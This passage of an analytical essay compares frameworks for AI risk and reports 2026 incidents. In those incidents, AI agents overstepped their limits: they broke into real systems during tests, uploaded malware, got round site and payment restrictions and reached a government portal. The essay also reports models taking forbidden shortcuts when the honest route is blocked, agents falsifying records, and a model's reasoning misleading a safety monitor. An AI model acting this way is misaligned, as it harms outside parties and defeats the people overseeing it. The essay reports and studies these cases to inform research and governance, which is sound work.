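Their main critics are the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most careful. Doctors, for example, started typing cases into ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The critics also think that most of the economy can adopt AI slowly without affecting the outcome. The adopters who matter in their scenario are governments,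 armed forces and above all the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is a normal technology in its effect on jobs, but concludes that its risks are not normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a workplace before using AI to break into a power grid. To protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find the weaknesses in their own systems. They think restricting models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download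 are not far behind the best.

They also admit that the American government has been bad at this kind of work, which is awkward because their case for staying calm depends on institutions doing their job. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, wants technical progress on alignment as well as better governance. A law that puts a person in charge of a system is of limited use if nobody knows how to make the system do what that person wants.

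### What adoption data and forecasts show

Software is the best early test of the diffusion claim, because coding agents are capable and face few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold, but software releases rose by only 30%.

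Much of this gap exists because writing code is only part of a team's work. Suppose it takes a third of the team's time, which is Narayanan's rough estimate, and AI makes it eight times faster. The whole job then takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 0.71, of the original time, so the team can release about 41% more. Even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be only 50%. But if AI also halved the time spent on deciding and delivering, the job would take 1/3 + 1/24, or 0.375, of the original time, and the team could release about 2.7 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't shorten deciding and delivering, because people need to understand software to take responsibility for it. The study measured the agents that existed at the time, so its results can't show whether they are right.

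Employment has also changed slowly. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that the number of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They could not count the self-employed. The slower growth is consistent with companies keeping their engineers and hiring fewer beginners.

The evidence on use is more mixed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It prefers to measure how much users will pay for AI, which in mid-2025 was growing unusually fast by historical standards.

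Even forecasters who expect very fast change have sometimes been too cautious. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American military first signs large contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them in mid-2025. AI's capabilities have also improved quickly, above all in software engineering, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has already taken over most of the work of writing code.

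Narayanan and Kapoor always said that methods could improve quickly while their effects came slowly, so fast progress does not refute them. It does weaken the arguments that rest on what AI cannot do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared the same month. His evidence on reliability is stronger. He and his colleagues measured whether agents succeed consistently, handle small changes and detect their own failures. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

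Narayanan also said in the keynote that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, which would require AI companies' systems to do most of the work of improving AI. An August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Given this condition, the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is mostly about whether the break will happen, and adoption figures from before it can't show whether it will.

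### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio takes the danger from agents much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio thinks that training models to imitate and please people can produce goals nobody intended, so developers have to change the training as well as leave out any instruction to act. Karnofsky had assumed that a program without such an instruction would have no goals.

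The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat what people say as evidence to explain, not as fact. If a landlord writes that the boiler works, it would consider two possible explanations, that the boiler does work and that the landlord wants to avoid a repair bill.

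Developers could also use it to guard an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm by averaging over theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

In an invented example, an agent at the housing charity tries to delete a folder of old case files, and the charity allows any action with less than a 2% chance of serious harm. One theory, which has a 90% probability, is that the files are duplicates and the chance of harm is 1%. The other, which has a 10% probability, is that some are the only copies and the chance of harm is 60%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%, so the guard blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

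In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan and doesn't describe a working system on the scale of commercial models. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. Predictions may also affect the events they predict by changing what people do, a problem that Bengio and his colleagues discuss. Gwern's economic argument applies too, because a company that sells agents will use a guard only if it is cheap, or if customers or the law require one. But the proposal suits the market of 2026 better than Karnofsky's did, since it offers a way to guard against harm from agents that companies have already sold.

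### The alternatives beside organology

The table compares these four views with Stiegler's. Farrell, Gopnik and others view large models as cultural technologies, but the table has no row for this view because it is close to organology on most of these points.

| View | Unit of analysis | Agency | Main harm feared | Who must act | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | A program and its user | Avoided by design: the program advises and a person acts | An agent with a slightly wrong goal | Programmers, and whoever can stop others from building agents | Tools mislead their users, or fall far behind agents in ability |
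| AI services (Drexler) | A network of bounded systems | Optional: agents are one product among many | Systems with open-ended goals and no bounds | Developers who build and combine services | Combined services routinely behave like one unbounded agent |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Organisations adopting a technology | Denied as a useful picture of AI's role in society | Accidents, misuse and inequality | Employers, courts, legislators and regulators | Sudden change across the economy, or loss of control despite ordinary oversight |
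| Scientist AI (Bengio) | A trained model and the agents it guards | Avoided by design: training rewards explanation | Agents that escape human control | AI developers, funders and governments | A large predictor acquires goals anyway, or fails to recognise dangerous actions |
| Organology (Stiegler) | Bodies, tools and institutions together | Left open: his followers disagree | Loss of knowledge | Users, schools, professions and public funders | Skill and variety hold up equally well whatever rules people follow |

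By these standards, tool AI has done worst as a forecast, because agents overtook it commercially, but it remains a sensible design for anyone free to choose it. Drexler's framework describes the components of current agents well but gives too little weight to the loop that joins them. The diffusion claim has held up so far, though the evidence runs only to mid-2026, and Scientist AI is still untested.

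Only organology treats the loss of knowledge as the central harm. The plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in the Turkish school was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it displayed answers and let pupils decide what to do with them. It was also a bounded service and had no goal that conflicted with theirs. A perfect Scientist AI could do the same damage if pupils copied its explanations.

Narayanan comes closest to Stiegler. In his keynote he warned of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. He also argued that science would lose its purpose without human understanding. But his remedies for the spiral are mostly personal habits, such as mastering a task before using AI for it. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working, which a junior adviser with forty open cases can't do unless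 her employer gives her the time.

One weakness in the case for normal technology is that it relies on control through institutions, which requires people who know enough to exercise it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who directs the machine that does the lifting. Today's engineers can supervise a coding agent partly because they spent years writing code themselves. If companies hire fewer beginners, and those they hire write little code, there may be fewer competent supervisors in fifteen years. Organology is useful here because it includes the question of where future supervisors will come from.

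General organology offers much less to an engineer. Stiegler did not explain how to separate a recommendation from an action, how to limit a system's time and resources, or how likely harm must be before a guard should step in. A charity that wanted to stop its agent from deleting case files would learn more from Karnofsky, Drexler or Bengio, who would suggest making the agent ask first, giving it access to one folder at a time, or having a second system check each deletion. Making the agent ask first still depends on the adviser who receives the request. If she has never had to work from the files, she can't know which ones matter and will probably approve the deletion.

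## Autonomous agents as a test of the organ view, 2025 and 2026

Several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are a hard test for general organology, whose remedies assume that a technical organ does not work against the people who set its rules. The agents had worked for many hours with nobody watching, and a rule that an agent must ask before it deletes a file works only if someone is there to answer. Some of the agents broke into other organisations' computers.

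### How agents work, and for how long

In engineering, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a task, makes a plan and chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

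This definition covers how engineers build the system but not how well it sticks to a goal, so an agent that forgot its task after every step would still meet the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) therefore lists goal-directed behaviour as a separate dimension. Its persistence scale starts with systems that abandon a task immediately, followed by those that last two or three steps.

The best agents now keep working far longer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its models got into outside systems during tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took almost 1,900 actions without a message from anyone.

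Agents are less dependable when a task is long and repetitive. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues asked two commercial coding agents to collect a set number of items, and a separate program checked the results. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks. At 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each version of the test.

### Measuring goal-directedness

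A model that does badly may lack the necessary ability, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by testing each skill on its own first. From the results they estimate what the model could achieve if it used all its abilities, and they define goal-directedness as:

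(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is the 1.5 cm it gained over random choice divided by the 2 cm it could have gained, or 0.75. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the only task, and urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

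In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small open model move through a grid towards a goal square. They used a second program to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, including its own position, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore probably mistakes about the surroundings. However, simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves, so the study does not show that the map guides them.

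Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. A mouse running towards cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks. Another program could not identify which task a network had learned from its internal settings. They conclude that a goal need not be inside an agent, and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from the agent's interactions with its surroundings.

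This conclusion suits organology, which also explains abilities by relations rather than by what is inside a person or a machine. But AI could lack inner purposes and still behave in a goal-directed way. Canguilhem may be right that every machine gets its purpose from a living being, but wherever that purpose came from, the argument from goals to risk requires only that people can predict the machine's behaviour by assuming a goal.

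### When the permitted route is blocked

How a model behaves when a rule stands between it and its goal is the important question for safety. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could reduce the service's resource use and request more money, or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

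The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, they took it in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%). When the researchers made it impossible to finish by the official procedure, they took it in 37 of 210 (17.6%). Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, models took it less often if it didn't help with the task, which suggests that they were responding to its usefulness.

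The models also differed widely. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In the budget task with no permitted solution, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

This experiment therefore gives some support to both the organ view and the agent view. An employer that leaves its agents no honest way to finish can expect many more violations, but some models will still obey the rules in the same workplace. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence that models were planning coherently against their users. Their tasks were short, however, and a good result on them doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which took no shortcuts in this experiment,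 was involved in one of Anthropic's four incidents.

### A hacking exercise on the real internet

All four incidents began in exercises that the same outside company had built for Anthropic. Anthropic identified the company as Irregular in its first account, in July. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, as is usual when developers test a model's hacking ability.

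Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository used by Python programmers, and later got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

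The organ view directs attention to the people who arranged the tests. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and at least one model had no working way to give up. Opus 4.6's incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a search of 141,006 test runs had missed it. An organologist would also suspect commercial haste, since the models were being tested before release, but Anthropic's account does not show that haste caused the mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly blames the set-up and denies that any model decided to break out.

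Anthropic's explanation in July was close to this. It described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete the task.

The evidence about Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also reran the incident from shortly before the model committed to uploading the software, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of the reruns, compared with 11%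 before, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped that plan completely.

The set-up cannot explain why models behaved differently in the same exercise. In Anthropic's simulation of it, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, since another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the difference between the models is harder to dismiss. Anthropic has since acknowledged both causes, describing a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned", as quoted by TechSpot.

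### Incidents outside hacking exercises

The exercises told models to attack something, but in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website while researching healthcare costs. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached combined health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to a server, though investigators had not confirmed this. Neither side reported evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

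The timeline supports the organ view. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing older activity after another incident, and waited until 10 September to email a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency took five more days to tell Australia's cybersecurity authority and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

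None of this explains why a model that needed statistics went beyond the public pages. The agent view does, since the model had a question to answer and found a way to get more data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour. Claude got round restrictions on data that required payment or permission, evaded limits on its own tool for reading web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

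Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose. These actions are therefore also hard to attribute to a faulty set-up, though the testers had some responsibility for them because they had chosen to run the model without its usual safeguards.

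### What each view would have predicted

Someone who had read Stiegler in 2025 could have predicted the slow reporting more easily than the break-ins. An inbox that staff check once a day is a small example of the lag he described between technology and institutions. A reader of his could also have expected confusion over responsibility when one company builds a test for another, but would have had no particular reason, from organology, to expect an agent to look for a way around a restriction.

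Omohundro did give such a reason. He expected systems to gather resources, and Mythos 5 at one point looked for money to pay for something its plan required. The result from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also fits, because models broke rules most often when breaking them was the only way to succeed.

Other facts fit the argument from goals less well. Anthropic found no attempt to escape oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task in the four incidents. A model that tries to abort its task is also a poor example of a system that resists being switched off. But in separate case studies, Anthropic describes agents that deceived people by altering records or hiding a change to a program, sometimes to protect another model.

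An ideal agent would also have weighed the evidence accurately, but Mythos 5 did not. It stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and it resembles the automatic routines that Stiegler thought no machine could interrupt. The unreleased research model did interrupt its own routine when it realised its targets were real, though in most reruns it continued the attack.

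The two views also suggest different remedies. An organologist would disconnect the tests from the internet, state which systems are off limits, give the model a way to stop and report a problem, and require companies to notify victims quickly. Someone who takes the agent view would change the model's training, test it on tasks it cannot complete honestly, and have another system block dangerous actions. Anthropic has used both kinds. It set new requirements for outside testers and began to block some actions as they happened. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report.

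Anthropic believes that isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. This strongly supports the organ view, but only for tests, because customers want agents that can use the web. An agent's own tendencies matter more when it has that access. Developers can make these tendencies worse by rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its training tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that incident. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated platform, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs.

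An agent can also weaken the supervision that organology relies on. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the record of Mythos 5's incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 meant to deceive anyone, but a hurried human supervisor who read the same explanation might have believed it too.

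### How organologists can reply

An organologist can answer that organs sometimes harm the body they belong to. In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks a person's joints without any purpose of its own. Stiegler allowed for such harm when he called every technical organ a pharmakon, which means both a remedy and a poison.

The comparison explains the harm but doesn't help anyone predict an agent's next step. Mythos 5 tried one route after another for hours. An observer who assumed it was pursuing the hidden text could have predicted that it would look for another route when one failed, whereas a doctor learns nothing by assuming that immune cells want to destroy a knee. The comparison also implies that someone should treat the organ itself, as doctors do when they give arthritis patients drugs that act on the immune system as well as advice on using their joints. The equivalent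 for AI is changing the model's training, and Stiegler offered no guidance on that.

Organologists can also point out that *Bifurcate* had already described the technosphere, the worldwide system of human technology, as functioning autonomously and escaping human control. But this claim is about the whole system, which nobody directs because millions of companies and users are responding to one another. Traffic jams similarly form without any driver choosing to cause one. The claim can't explain why Mythos 5 did more harm than Mythos 5.1 in the same exercise, or help a company decide which of them to connect to the internet.

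A better reply is that agency belongs to the firm and its models together, much as navigation on Hutchins's ship belonged to the whole team. OpenAI chose the model, gave it tools and decided how closely to watch it. This reply correctly places responsibility with the company, as Australia's prime minister did.

However, a firm and its model can pursue different things. Anthropic wanted to know how well its models could hack, but had nothing to gain from attacks on strangers. Employers have the same problem with people. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The targets explain why so many employees did it, but an investigator would have to study the employees as well as the bank to understand why others refused.

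These replies successfully defend the claim that AI agents are organs, because agents depend on companies, tools and rules that strongly affect what they do. They are also a concession that a technical organ can pursue a goal in ways its makers did not want. Alombert may be right that there is no mind behind the behaviour, but that is no longer a good reason to dismiss questions about what a system is trying to achieve.

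The concession also has limits, because the goal in Anthropic's four incidents came from an exercise and ended with it. No model therefore had a lasting reason to preserve itself or resist correction. The argument from goals to risk concerns systems that pursue objectives for much longer than 34 hours. A housing charity's agent with a standing instruction to prevent evictions would be a better test, because it would never finish its task and would always have a use for more data, more money and fewer restrictions.

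## Research and governance priorities that follow

Organologists offer little help with testing an agent of that kind, because their priorities concern the people around an AI system. Other researchers who study AI in its social setting have produced more complete plans. Legislators have also begun to write rules, but mostly for different dangers.

### What organologists ask for

Organologists have stated some of the priorities below themselves. The rest are inferences from their theory.

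1. Measure people's abilities before and after they adopt AI. In her conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, Alombert asks why digital companies don't study side effects before a mass release, as drug companies do. IRI's planned AI clinic would collect workers' own accounts of what has changed. Testing what people can do unaided, on dates fixed in advance, is an inference.

2. Keep people practising work that AI can do. Alombert thinks children should write out multiplications before they use a calculator, and learn to construct an argument with a pencil before they write prompts. Verdier mentions that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship. Regular practice for adults who are already qualified is an inference.

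3. Fund tools for interpretation and debate, as *Bifurcate* proposes. Alombert would add small, specialised models that automate only the tasks people have collectively agreed to automate.

4. Give users a say in design. *Bifurcate* wants groups to help design their own platforms. Alombert proposes a right to adjust a chatbot's settings, and suggests that regulators could treat its use of "I" as a deceptive design.

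5. Protect the sources that people and models share. IRI calls for open licences written for machine use, and for a record that follows a text from its collection to the answers that draw on it. Monitoring whether forums and encyclopedias still attract contributors is an inference.

6. Pay for contributions to those sources. IRI suggests taxing revenue that companies earn at the expense of jobs, or letting groups of contributors bargain collectively. The fund that Alombert and Giraud proposed would serve the same purpose, and so would contributory income.

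Measurement should come first because its results affect how strong the case is for most of the other priorities. If trainees reasoned just as well after years with an AI scribe, a hospital would have little reason to make them write notes themselves. Requiring a complete record of sources is the least practical priority, since an answer can depend slightly on each of millions of texts.

None of the six priorities concerns a model's goals. Alombert accepts that companies should align AI with moral goals, but objects that society has not agreed on them. She would ask whether a company should offer a chatbot to teenagers at all before asking whether its answers match the company's values.

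### Evaluating more than the model

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar objection in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). That year the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models and prepared an international summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was too narrow for the questions that mattered. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system as part of the institutions and people that use it.

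Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this approach into a plan for testing. They worked at Google DeepMind and borrowed from safety engineering the idea that accidents often come from the way parts interact, even if each part works. They proposed three layers of evaluation:

1. Capability tests examine the system by itself, for instance how often it makes factual errors.
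2. Human-interaction tests examine people using it, for instance whether they believe the errors. Some of these have to run for a long time, because some effects appear only after repeated use.
3. Systemic tests examine the wider setting, for instance whether the errors damage trust in public information.

The team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023. Most belonged to the first layer, and three-quarters covered only text. Researchers have since run many experiments on the second layer, including experiments on skill, but usually after companies had released the models.

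The second and third layers can cover nearly everything an organologist would want to measure. Weidinger and colleagues list the growing similarity of creative work as a systemic risk, for example. Organology adds to this list of harms an explanation of how a school's grading or a hospital's staffing produces them.

Sociotechnical researchers and technical safety researchers have often been at odds. But in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), people from both groups found significant overlap in the outcomes they wanted.

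### Whose values a model follows

One way to answer Lazar and Nelson's question is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well at language and mathematics. Participants had a say in how the chatbot should answer, but not in where people should use it, which is the decision Alombert would put first.

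Other researchers doubt that one set of rules can suit everybody. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of "pluralistic" alignment. For example, a tenant might ask a charity's chatbot whether to withhold rent until the landlord mends the heating. The chatbot could set out the range of reasonable answers, answer from a viewpoint that the user or the charity has chosen, or give each answer about as often as people in the population would. All three preserve variety in what the model can say, but they don't guarantee variety among its users.

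*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to organology. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm if the operator's goals are bad for others, so people have to align AI and institutions together. It also describes how a user's wish can change as it passes through a company. A recommender records the wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

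Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how engineers represent values. A ranking of preferences can't distinguish a value from an addiction, because both make someone return to an app. Written rules, such as the constitutions and specifications that AI companies give their models, don't define what counts as a value and leave the model to interpret vague words. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she values. With such a model, an assistant could recognise that someone who asks about health cares more about having the energy to enjoy life than about living as long as possible.

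Thick models would also distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. Organology needs a distinction like this because Stiegler held that tools always shape what people want but gave no clear test for when this is harmful. However, reflection may not help the doctor who never learned to write notes and doesn't miss the skill. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

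### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it:

1. People keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their interests partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

2. These systems also serve people because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumers' spending makes up about 70%. A state that lives on workers' taxes depends on their cooperation.

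3. If AI can do most work better or more cheaply, companies and governments will have reason to replace people. Those that refuse will tend to lose to competitors.

4. People then lose wages and bargaining power. They may keep the vote, but the state has less need to please them.

5. A remedy in one place can cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

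In this account, every AI system may be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A hospital could therefore lose expertise because of a forecast, even a wrong one. Stiegler's theory includes the same loss, but he put less emphasis on expectations as a cause.

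The fourth step is the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work yet do well politically in many democracies, which suggests that votes and property can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But their states still need other people's labour, so their position doesn't show what would happen if nobody's were needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. A society whose courts, schools and power grids were failing might not be able to keep building data centres.

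Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence, and suggest indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Stiegler would measure knowledge, which people can lack even when they have influence. For example, a hospital board can have full authority over an AI system that none of its members understands.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It counts an interaction as disempowering if the interaction moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not her own, or actions that conflict with her values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably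 than average, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether AI is good for them. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, writing "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Stiegler would call this loss proletarianization. The example is not clear-cut, because the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 after a gap of almost twenty years, partly for fear that an attacker could disable GPS. A crew may need a skill even if no individual member misses it, and a study of single conversations can't detect that kind of loss, however many conversations it includes.

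Researchers pursuing any of these agendas still need to study a model's own aims. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual systems is not sufficient, but some of their remedies require it. They suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and a delegate that broke rules whenever the permitted route was blocked could seriously harm its client. Edelman and colleagues also want AI agents that reason well about norms, and someone would have to test whether they do. Alombert's proposals include no such tests, and after the break-ins of 2026 organologists have good reason to add them.

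### Assessing the hospital's scribe

Suppose the hospital has 120 trainee doctors. For an organological assessment, it could give the AI scribe to half of its departments, chosen by lottery, and to the rest a year later. At the start and end of that year, every trainee would examine actors playing patients, write the notes unaided and explain which diagnoses they had considered.

The waiting group is essential because trainees are supposed to improve. In an invented result, trainees with the scribe go from 60 points to 66, while those without it go from 60 to 72. A before-and-after test would report a gain of 6 points. The estimated effect of the scribe is the difference between the two gains:

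(66 − 60) − (72 − 60) = −6

The trainees with the scribe have lost no skills, but they have learned half as much as the others. Medical educators fear this "never-skilling," and a survey asking doctors whether their skills had declined would not detect it.

Experienced doctors need a different test. The hospital could test them on a day without the scribe and again after several weeks without it. If their scores recovered, they had probably been less attentive on the first day, as the Polish endoscopists may have been, and had not lost the skill.

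The assessment should also cover the institution, recording whether senior doctors still correct trainees' notes, how many extra patients the hospital books in the time saved, and who can change the scribe's template. It should measure the accuracy of diagnoses too, because the hospital might reasonably accept worse notes if trainees diagnosed patients equally well.

A sociotechnical evaluation would add questions about patients and other groups of users. The scribe may make more mistakes with some accents, or when an interpreter is present, and a tired doctor may trust a fluent note too much. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing in settings such as hospitals because people often use a system differently from the way its designers intended. Evaluators would also examine wider effects, such as whether insurers pay more for the same care.

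Now suppose the vendor turns the scribe into an agent that completes the patient's record, chooses billing codes and orders follow-up tests. The agent can't submit one form without the result of a lung examination, which the doctor didn't perform. An honest agent would leave the form unfinished and tell her, but another might write that the lungs were clear.

Reading a random sample of ordinary notes is a poor way to catch invented examinations. If auditors check 300 notes and find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a hospital with 2,000 visits a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 false records daily. The false records may also be concentrated in the few cases where the agent has no honest way to finish its task.

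Testers therefore have to create those cases. They could vary whether the instructions mention revenue and whether the agent has reason to think someone is checking, then repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. They should also check whether the agent opens patient records it has no reason to see. Neither the trainees' scores nor interviews with patients would reveal this behaviour reliably.

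The right order depends on what the system can do. For a scribe that only drafts notes, the hospital would learn more from funding the trial with trainees. An agent that can order medical tests should pass the behavioural tests before the hospital connects it to real records, since a single bad action could hurt a patient long before anyone noticed a decline in skill.

### What the law requires

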